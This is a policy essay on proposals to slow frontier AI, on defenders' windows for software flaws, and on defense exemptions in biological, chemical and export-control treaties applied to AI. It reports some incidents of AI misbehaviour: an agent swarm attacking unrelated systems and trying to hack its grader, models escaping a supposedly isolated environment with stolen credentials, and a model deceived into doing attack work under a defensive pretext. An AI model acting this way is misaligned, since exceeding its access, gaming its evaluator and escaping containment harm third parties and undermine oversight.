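*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) explains why attacks might multiply like this. Skilled labor has been scarce, so attackers have had to choose between elaborate attacks on a few valuable targets and crude automated attacks on thousands. AI agents could tailor attacks to thousands of targets, and this could be profitable even if most attempts failed. If an attempt costs $1 and one in 1,000 succeeds, the attacker makes money when a successful attack brings in more than $1,000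 on average.

Zhuo and colleagues, like Saxe, doubt that safeguards inside a model will stop attackers. People can retrain an open-weight model, and filtering its training data leaves its general ability to reason about code intact, as Moonshot's modest results with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build the best offensive agents they can, train them in simulated networks where success is easy to measure, and keep them in isolated, audited test ranges. The public would get only defensive agents, which would learn from the offensive ones and specialize in detecting, explaining and repairing flaws.

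This plan assumes that defensive agents are much less useful to attackers than offensive ones, yet an agent that can explain the cause of a flaw has already done a good part of an attacker's work. It also assumes that the test ranges will contain the agents, although Zhuo and colleagues themselves argue that restricted models can leak. Amodei describes a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but anyone who deliberately trains agents to be expert attackers would need much stronger containment than that.

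### Give defenders a head start

In its letter, OpenAI argues that there is a "defenders' window", a limited period in which AI lets people fix old weaknesses before attacks become much more common. OpenAI wants every organization to treat security with the urgency of an ongoing incident, and security companies to judge their progress by how many organizations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether their fixes work. It says governments should fund essential services that can't afford to act, and speed up programs that give trusted defenders access to powerful models. It says AI companies should provide model access, "significant funding", training and hands-on help. The letter doesn't call for slower AI development.

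This omission is striking because AI companies have a large influence on how long the window lasts. They decide when to train the next model, when to release it and how well to guard it against theft. A hospital can only work faster within the window, but a frontier developer can also lengthen it. The letter attributes the short window to models "around the world" becoming more capable, as if the companies had no control over the pace. The pace is partly outside their control, since no American company decides what Chinese developers build. But open-weight models have been following the leading closed ones by a few months, so if the leading companies slowed down, the developers behind them might slow down too.

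OpenAI sells the kind of model it wants defenders to use, so it has a commercial interest in this remedy. Its practical advice is still good. The Project Glasswing results suggest that fixing flaws is harder to speed up than finding them, and much of the letter is about staff, money and verified fixes. OpenAI also recommends cheaper models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems. If cheaper models can handle most defensive tasks, defenders have less need of the next generation, so this advice fits well with slower development.

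About two weeks later, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, joined Amodei in calling on companies to slow frontier development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

### Slow down so that protection can catch up

Amodei's position had changed over the summer. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed that independent testers check them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government would be able to block a model that failed.

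By September he thought this was not enough. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared that it would outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The incident with OpenAI's agents also made him worry that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because it wasn't clear what anyone would do with the time. The models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models can, so he thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means getting models to behave as their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

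1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that an employee has. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

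Amodei mostly wants time to make the models themselves safe. But slowing down could also help the people who have to patch software, and their situation is easier to quantify.

Suppose defenders get a new generation of models every six months. Each generation exposes flaws that take eight months to fix, and attackers get an equivalent model six months after defenders do. Attackers can therefore exploit the flaws for two months before defenders finish fixing them.

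If the leading company waits three months before giving its model to anyone and nobody else slows down, attackers who rely on other developers' models still have an equivalent in month 6. Defenders start in month 3 and finish in month 11, so the exposure grows from two months to five. This is a good argument against one company slowing down alone, but it depends on where attackers get their tools. If they steal or copy the leader's model, the wait delays them until month 9, and the exposure is still two months.

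Defenders who need eight months for each generation but get only six fall further behind with each one. They finish the second batch of fixes in month 16, four months after attackers can use those flaws, and the third batch is six months late. If every developer slows down so that generations come nine months apart, defenders finish each batch with a month to spare.

| What changes | Exposure, first generation | Second | Third |
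|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| The leader alone waits three months each time | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Everyone slows to nine-month generations, and attackers stay six months behind | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Everyone slows to nine-month generations, and attackers fall nine months behind | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody slows, but defenders fix each batch in five months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row supports OpenAI's letter. In this example, helping defenders fix flaws three months faster does more good than slowing everyone by three months, unless the slowdown also holds attackers back. But money alone doesn't let hospitals test and install patches faster, so relying only on faster fixing would be risky.

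A slowdown also takes a long time to clear an existing backlog. After three fast generations, defenders have six months of unfinished work when the fourth arrives. If later generations came nine months apart, defenders would catch up by only one month each time and need four and a half years to clear the backlog. If they came twelve months apart, defenders would need less than two years.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would include limits on the speed of development. Amodei still rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also wrote that AI systems are likely to be "among our best tools for defending" against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

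According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws partly on Reuters, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The post also reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Such a wait doesn't keep the current model from defenders, so it avoids the main drawback in the second row of the table. But if the training delay makes the next model six weeks late, and neither rivals nor attackers slow down, the exposure in the example grows from two months to three and a half.

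Superville and Tang also report that David Sacks, a technology investor who advises the White House, replied to the September essay. He wrote that the AI leaders set the pace themselves and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. This is a fair challenge to the industry as a whole, but a single company can't make that agreement alone, and Amodei says some forms of coordination face legal obstacles.

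In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a more damaging criticism of Anthropic's strategy, which is to compete at the frontier and set an example of safe practice that others feel pressure to copy. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz argues that the example also leads others to race toward superintelligence, and that Anthropic's standards are still far too low to justify this. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In the timing example, a company that sets good standards could still leave defenders worse off if its competition with others shortens the time between generations.

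### Build the protective technology first

Developers would not need to slow everything down if they could speed up protective technologies and slow only dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in 2002 under the name differential technological development. He argued that people may be unable to stop a technology forever but can influence which technologies arrive first. For example, a vaccine is worth far more if it arrives before an engineered virus than after it.

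This principle doesn't always favor slowing AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers whether it would be better for superintelligence to arrive before other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology, because a safe superintelligence could help protect people from them. People can therefore cite the principle in favor of either speed or delay, depending on how safe they expect AI to be.

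Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a related idea, d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for several words, including defense, decentralization and democracy. He wants people to build much more technology that makes attacks harder without giving a central authority more power. His examples include cleaner indoor air, which slows the spread of disease, and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification.

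Better air filters are an easy case for favoring defensive technology, because they protect people from both natural and engineered diseases and have little obvious offensive use. Formal verification has slightly more offensive potential, since trying to prove a program correct can reveal a flaw, but a finished proof mostly helps the program's owner. The principle works much less well for frontier models, because improving a model's ability to patch software usually also improves its ability to break into it, as happened with Mythos Preview.

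Defense is difficult in biology even with good tools. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Amodei as seeing "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology". He explains that a disease spreads by itself, while defenders must quickly organize detection, vaccination and treatment for large numbers of people. Giving defenders a powerful model a few months early might be enough to protect a web browser, but it would not be enough to vaccinate a country. The case for building protection first, and for not building the dangerous capability until that protection exists, is therefore strongest in biology.

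Buterin accepts that protective technology might not arrive in time. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he took seriously the possibility that superintelligence was only a few years away. He first suggested legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI. If that proved too weak, he would support a pause in which governments cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Large AI chips would need new digital signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for all the chips or none, so no government could exempt its own.

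Buterin answers Amodei's question about what to do with the extra time with a list of protective technologies to build. In the timing example, a two-year gap after the fourth generation would let defenders clear the whole backlog, while a one-year gap would leave them with two months of work. But defenders also use AI to find and fix flaws, and many of them run it in large data centers. Cutting computing power by 90% or more would slow them too, unless the authorities reserved some for them, which Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures would make difficult.

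Few advocates of defensive technology also have a plan for stopping dangerous technology. Buterin is enthusiastic about building defenses but still supports a drastic limit, provided it applies to everyone. His proposal would need the agreement of at least the United States and China.

### Stay ahead of China

Trump used the need for protection to argue against slowing down. He worried about giving up the lead over China, and said winning would help address the risks of AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said that losing the edge over China "would be a national security threat".

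Amodei shares much of this view. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Anthropic's paper about 2028 similarly argues that democracies must lead in AI and that the United States should not squander its advantage. But according to Mowshowitz's summary of his argument, Amodei also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down.

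The size of a country's lead limits how long it can slow down without falling behind. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and American companies begin to take nine months over each generation of models while Chinese companies continue to take six. The lead shrinks to three months after one generation and disappears after the second. Over those two generations, American companies would gain six useful months for safety work. After that, they could keep the slower pace without falling behind only if China slowed down too, either by agreement or because it lacked the chips to continue.

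In his argument, Trump doesn't say how large a lead is enough. If the United States must always be as far ahead as possible, there is never a good time to slow down. Being ahead of China also does little to protect an American hospital unless the government or the companies use the lead for that purpose. Criminals can download a Chinese open-weight model, and the hospital's computers are still unpatched whichever country has the best model.

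China rejected Amodei's essay immediately. Amodei had asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt efforts to govern AI.

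TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Beijing. The phrase is not in Xinhua's or the Associated Press's reports of Guo's remarks, so it may come from another Chinese official or from state media. Western writers had made the same comparison. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* responded to Amodei's June essay, which proposed a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny them to adversaries.

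The Chinese objection has some force, whatever China's motives. Amodei says that a worldwide slowdown "will require cooperation with China", but his plan would keep China short of chips. A government that expects a mutual slowdown to hold it permanently in second place has little reason to want one. In the earlier example of two countries deciding whether to race, each valued mutual restraint at 4 and racing against a restrained rival at 3. If China values mutual restraint at 2.5, it does better by racing, whatever the United States does, so inspections and promises will not persuade it to hold back.

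Amodei could reply that the United States can't safely slow down without the chip limits, since China might use the time to overtake it. The chip limits could make it safer for the United States to slow down and also give China a reason not to join in.

John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will too. The two governments have made a little progress on this. Xi visited Washington in late September, and Amodei's November essay welcomed White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But on October 2, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down calls for closer cooperation. Instead he announced a voluntary AI accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies.

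### Does the language of protection lower standards?

Some critics think that both the companies and the government use this language to escape ordinary safety rules. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, made this argument in a 2025 paper about national security. They say AI companies and some AI safety organizations have cited a supposed arms race and speculative catastrophes to justify taking greater risks with military AI. They call this "safety revisionism" because it replaces established engineering methods and terms with vaguer ones.

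In older industries, regulators decide how much risk is acceptable before they judge a product. Aviation authorities, for example, expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Amodei's June essay uses aviation as its model, but its list of requirements refers to "unacceptable risks" and gives no figure. Without a figure, a government eager to stay ahead of China can call almost any risk acceptable.

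This criticism applies better to some defensive arguments than to others. Trump cited the race with China when he played down the need for government checks, which is close to what Khlaaf and Myers West describe. Amodei, however, cites the dangers of AI to ask for mandatory testing, which would raise standards for most developers. Khlaaf and Myers West's remedy is hard to apply to frontier models. Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft part fails by testing thousands of copies, but nobody has a comparable way to estimate how often a model will help someone build a weapon. Even so, they point to a useful test, which is that someone who says an AI system is needed for protection should be willing to let it go through the same checks as any other system that could kill people.

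### A disputed request to pause

In December 2026, a dispute over encryption tested a narrower limit. Encryption scrambles data so that outsiders can't read it, and it protects bank transfers and private messages. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the US government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break it. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the results.

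The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, has disputed accounts that it asked companies to pause their research, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies defended the tests by arguing that "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act". They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar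 discoveries. The statement didn't mention a pause, but the companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

Both positions are defensive. The officials wanted to avoid creating something China could steal, and the companies wanted to warn people in time. Which is right depends partly on how long it takes to replace the old encryption, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them once someone breaks the encryption.

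Suppose a hospital needs two years to switch to post-quantum encryption, its records must stay private for ten years, and an adversary will be able to break the old encryption in five. The adversary could read a record sent just before the switch for the last seven of its ten years. If a pause in research delays the break by a year, the record is exposed for six years instead. If an early warning leads the hospital to switch a year sooner, everything it sends in the second year is safe. The warning therefore helps more than the pause, as long as the hospital acts on it.

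But the weaknesses the companies had found and reported to the government were enough to justify a warning, and on December 2 the NSA publicly advised organizations to switch. Further work on attacks against the old encryption would add little to that warning and would give a thief more to steal. Defenders still need to know whether the new standards are sound, so a sensible pause would stop work on those attacks but allow researchers to keep testing them.

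VandeHei also reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, fear of China has led the government to oppose a general slowdown in public while imposing narrower ones in private. Officials may accept restraint much more easily when they can name a particular discovery and imagine a rival using it than when they are asked to slow everything down.

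The NSA's public advice to switch is evidence of a defensive purpose, since switching will eventually make the agency's own eavesdropping harder. But outsiders see only what an agency publishes, as with software flaws, and the NSA could use the weaknesses to read foreign messages until the rest of the world switches.

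## Can an agreement limit a technology and still exempt defense?

A defense exemption is a clause that allows, for protective purposes, something an agreement otherwise limits or bans. A pause in encryption research would need one to let researchers test the new standards. Negotiators can limit the exemption to a named purpose, such as making vaccines; to certain users, such as licensed laboratories; to a fixed quantity; or to declared places.

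The ABM Treaty was unusual in limiting defenses. Governments more often limit a dangerous thing but allow protection against it, as they did for germs, poison gas and hacking tools.

### Germs: a permitted purpose and no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in April 1972, bans members from developing, making or keeping germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The convention does not specify permitted quantities and has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States each had a veto.

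A fixed limit on quantity would not have worked well anyway, because germs multiply. With enough room and food, one gram of bacteria that doubles every hour becomes about a tonne in 20 hours. The size of a country's stock is therefore a poor guide to how much it could have next week.

The Soviet Union joined the treaty and soon began breaking it. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that made vaccines and medicines, and used it to hide a weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not send inspectors. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

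The exemption made this program easier to hide, because an inspector who found fermenters and anthrax in a Soviet plant would have seen roughly what a vaccine factory contains. It didn't cause the program, since leaders willing to lie could have lied about any clause. On the Soviet side, Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he believed the United States had a secret program of its own until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found none.

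On September 4, 2001, The New York Times revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to study how it would spread its contents. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment to learn whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered, to test the American vaccine against it.

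All three projects had a plausible protective purpose, and the factory made only harmless bacteria. The bomblet was the hardest to justify, because the exemption covers only germs and toxins. A separate clause bans weapons "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" and has no exception for defense. Government lawyers disagreed about whether that clause covered a bomblet with no germs and no fuse. U.S. officials would surely have called it a violation if they had caught Iran secretly building one for defensive tests.

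Six weeks before the article, the United States had rejected a way of dealing with such doubts. Negotiators in Geneva had spent more than six years on a protocol under which members would declare their biodefense programs and accept visits. On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said his government could not support the draft, even with changes. He argued that the visits wouldn't catch a determined cheater, that they could expose trade and national security secrets, and that the protocol could weaken existing export controls.

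The argument about cheaters is serious, because a clean inspection report could create false confidence. But Alibek's tour suggests that visits can reassure a suspicious rival even if they can't detect cheating. The argument about secrets points to a general problem with defense exemptions. The exempt work was part of what the United States least wanted other countries to see, partly because a full account of a country's defenses also shows where they are weak.

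Stocks kept for protective purposes can also be dangerous in themselves. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory had sent them, although a later review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

### Poison gas: one tonne and a short list of places

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also permits protective work, but with limits that inspectors can check. Its strictest rules cover a list of chemicals, such as sarin and VX, that have few uses except as weapons. A country may hold at most one tonne of them in total for research, medical and protective purposes. It may make them for protective purposes at one declared small-scale facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 liters. It may also make up to 10 kilograms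 a year at one other approved site. Inspectors from the treaty's agency visit both sites.

The rules are tighter for protective work than for medical research. A university laboratory may make less than 100 grams a year for medical research without declaring itself, but nobody may make any amount for protective purposes outside the two approved sites. The negotiators evidently thought a weapons program would most likely describe its work as protective.

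About 10 milligrams of VX on the skin can kill, so one tonne contains, in theory, 100 million fatal doses. But armies had planned to use far more, because most of the agent in a gas attack misses its targets. The United States declared about 28,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and Russia about 40,000. One tonne is plenty for testing masks and antidotes but much too little for chemical warfare on that scale.

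Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed all the stocks they declared, and the United States finished last, in July 2023. The treaty's worst failures happened outside the exemption. Investigators from its agency concluded that the Syrian air force used chemical weapons after Syria joined in 2013. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent to poison a former spy in Salisbury in 2018. The one-tonne limit on agents kept for exempt purposes does not stop an assassin, who needs only a tiny amount. Russian officials also used the exemption to deflect blame, hinting that the poison came from Britain's own protective laboratory at Porton Down, a few miles from Salisbury.

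### Hacking tools: the exemption that came four years late

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 they added controls on tools for "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's protections to take data or control. They were targeting companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. But the rule covered the tools and know-how for creating such code, which much security research also involves. Someone who found a flaw in a foreign company's product and sent the company a working exploit might need an export license.

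*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes the objections to the controls. They hindered researchers from sharing vulnerabilities across borders, as well as international bug-bounty programs, which pay people for reporting flaws. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, Google said it might have to request thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses. Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of Japan's version. Meanwhile, Italy gave Hacking Team, one of the best-known spyware companies, a general export license and revoked it only in 2016, after a leak exposed the company's customers.

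The members amended the rule in December 2017 to exempt technical exchanges for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. The American version, which took effect in 2022, considers both a tool's purpose and its user. Exporters can send the controlled tools to most destinations without a license, but face restrictions on exports to government customers in countries Washington distrusts. The rule makes allowances for customers such as banks, insurers and hospitals in those countries.

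These rules restricted defenders for years before the exemption was added, which is the opposite of the biological treaty's problem. They also have no inspectors. Each government decides which of its own exporters get a license, and the Italian case shows how much those decisions can depend on the government.

### Purposes, quantities and places in AI

If an AI agreement exempted defensive purposes, they would be hard to distinguish from attacks. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from someone about to patch a program or someone about to break into it. A Chinese state-backed group that Anthropic caught in 2025 exploited this ambiguity. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, its operators convinced Anthropic's model that it was doing defensive security testing, and the model then did an estimated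 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the attacks.

A fixed limit on quantity works for nerve agents because protection takes grams and war takes tonnes. With AI tools that search for software flaws, defenders need more computing than attackers, because a defender has to search every program it runs, while an attacker may need a flaw in only one. If searching a program costs $1,000 in computing, a company with 500 programs needs $500,000. Any limit high enough for that company would also let a criminal search 500 programs.

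Quantities are much more useful for limiting training. A US export rule from January 2025, which never took effect, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice, so that much training would take about a month on 100,000 of these chips and about eight years on 1,000.

An agreement could therefore let a health agency or a security company keep 1,000 chips, whatever their purpose. That would be ample for most biosurveillance but too few to train a frontier model from scratch in a useful amount of time. The limit would have to fall as training became more efficient. It also wouldn't stop the owner from running hacking agents or from training an open-weight model further, which needs far less computing power.

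The nearest AI equivalent of a declared chemical facility is an isolated test range like the ones Zhuo and colleagues propose, but isolation is harder to guarantee for software. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models, running with reduced safeguards in an environment the company thought was isolated, had obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Sovereign by necessity?* blames the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to seal the environment, which seems right. It also means that inspectors would have to check a declared AI facility's isolation as carefully as its inventory.

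### Trusted users

AI companies mostly exempt defenders by choosing which users count as defenders. Anthropic picked the members of Project Glasswing, while OpenAI takes applications. Someone has to make that choice. An OpenAI researcher, Fouad Matin, said in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), but the release he was discussing began with vetted security companies, organizations and researchers.

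OpenAI's program began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of a product line called Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general-purpose models that block fewer security requests, for work such as analyzing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security, including for building exploits. OpenAI tested how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits. The Red model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%, while the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% without Blue access and 2.0% with it.

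Blue approval therefore gives access to almost none of the most dangerous skills this test measures. OpenAI has combined two kinds of exemption by checking who the users are and then limiting what most of them can ask for.

The checks on individuals are fairly strict. Applicants must provide a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also be adults and sign in with a physical security key. Daybreak isn't available in every region. Organizations describe their security work and abilities, and only they can apply for Red. OpenAI lets users test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass the access on to customers. GPT-6 Cyber, announced in November, requires a separate approval. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*,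 reports that OpenAI trained it to be more cautious about users' intentions. Even so, OpenAI tells customers on its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

A list of trusted users can also leave out people who belong on it. In August OpenAI removed Blue access from some individuals while correcting what it called a technical issue in its verification process. It apologized and invited them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. One of them, who had used the service for more than a month, wrote in the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that they reapplied and got a message that the account was ineligible. Support staff said they could not restore the earlier approval. Others in the thread reported similar trouble. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people this affected,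 and some may have been ineligible all along. But OpenAI allowed no appeals at the time, and by November its support staff still could not override a decision, whereas a researcher who loses a government license can usually at least ask for a reason.

The program is also small compared with the number of defenders. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces and promised $1 billion in subsidized access and support. The United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems, so the program would reach only 4% of them even if every approved organization ran one. OpenAI's partners are building its models into more than 35 security products and services, which should reach many more defenders.

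Foreign governments will care most about who is on the list of approved users. OpenAI's list includes defense organizations and law enforcement, some of which may attack networks as well as protect them. In September OpenAI offered Daybreak to the Ukrainian government to protect civilian infrastructure. That is a good use, but Russian officials can't check whether Ukraine will use it only for that. Anthropic's partners may all be defenders, but *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers with the NSA for offensive cyber operations.

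### When a government decides who counts as a defender

In June 2026, Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to more organizations abroad. On June 12, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a license before giving its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. That included foreigners inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

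*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that the letter cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. The government never published the letter, and people disagree about what prompted it. Tech Policy Press reports that another company had told officials that it had bypassed the model's safeguards. A security researcher who saw that company's work described it as defensive research. If the researcher is right, the order that shut out foreign defenders began with a dispute about what counts as defense.

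Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos. Fable became available abroad again on July 1, with tighter safeguards. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to approved partners in the United States (eNCA, *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, 2026).

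Nationality is a poor way to identify defenders. As written, the June order would have let an American criminal keep using the models while cutting off a French hospital. If Alex Stamos is right, it also did little to keep such skills from attackers. Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed research on Fable and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). He works for an AI security company, which gives him an interest in access, but other security experts also criticized the order.

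Excluding foreign defenders could also speed up the race. *Sovereign by necessity?* compares the June order to America's control over GPS. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite systems. After the order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. If even allies decide they need their own frontier models, there will be more competitors to bring into any agreement to slow down.

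Restricting a model to a list of users doesn't work if its weights are public. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

### What proposed AI agreements exempt

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that the United States, Britain and the European Union signed in September 2024, excludes national defense entirely and lets members exclude activities that protect national security. The EU's AI Act likewise excludes systems used solely for military, defense or national security purposes. In both texts, "defense" covers whatever armed forces do, including attack. These exemptions show governments' starting position, but they may not predict what governments would accept in an agreement to slow a race, because both texts are mainly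 about rights and product safety.

Proposals to pause or cap AI usually protect defensive work by leaving it outside the limit. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, so anyone could have kept using existing models for defense. A 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium would allow only one secure international laboratory to develop advanced AI, while everyone else could build narrow systems. A draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 mainly exempts training runs by size. It would ban those above 10²⁴ operations, although an international body could make exceptions in fields it considered safe, such as medical technology.

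Anthropic took a stricter position in June 2026. In a passage Goldstein quotes, it wrote that a meaningful slowdown would need leading laboratories in several countries to stop "under the same conditions". The passage makes no exception for defensive work, and Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures would make one hard to grant.

Critics can object that all of these would leave defenders with today's models. That matters little if the limit holds, because attackers would have the same models. But if one country secretly trained a stronger model, the limit on defenders would matter a great deal, and those elsewhere would want permission to train one too.

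An exemption for defense would undo the agreement. Models get better at finding software flaws as their general abilities improve, as happened with Mythos Preview, so any developer could truthfully describe its next frontier model as a defensive project. The Biological Weapons Convention also allows protective work, but most of that work doesn't require building the weapon. In AI, the strongest defensive tool may be the model that the agreement is meant to prevent.

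A better answer to secret cheating is to detect it early and agree in advance on how to respond. Members could, for example, suspend the limit together if inspectors found a violation. Negotiators could also choose a limit that doesn't restrict defenders, such as Amodei's proposed waiting period.

### What an outsider could check

Inspectors in an AI agreement would have an easier time counting things than judging motives.

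| Exemption for | What outsiders could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A purpose | Published patches and research | Any work the owner doesn't publish |
| Certain users | Their names and identities, if the list is public | What they do with the model |
| A quantity | Chip sales, electricity use, the number of chips on site | What the chips are running |
| Declared places | Equipment, network connections and records at each site | Sites that nobody declared |

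Companies could make exemptions for approved customers easier to verify by letting an independent auditor sample the records of what those customers did. But the records would describe weaknesses in real networks, so few governments would show them to a rival. The United States had a similar worry about visits to its biodefense laboratories. The auditor could instead report only how many customers had broken the rules.

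A US rule from November 2026 shows how governments might enforce limits inside data centers they don't own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip exports to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. It exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts. Data centers have to investigate their customers, including who owns them. They can measure how much computing a customer rents, but checking that the customer really uses it for recommendations is much harder, so the exemption by purpose is the weakest part of the rule.

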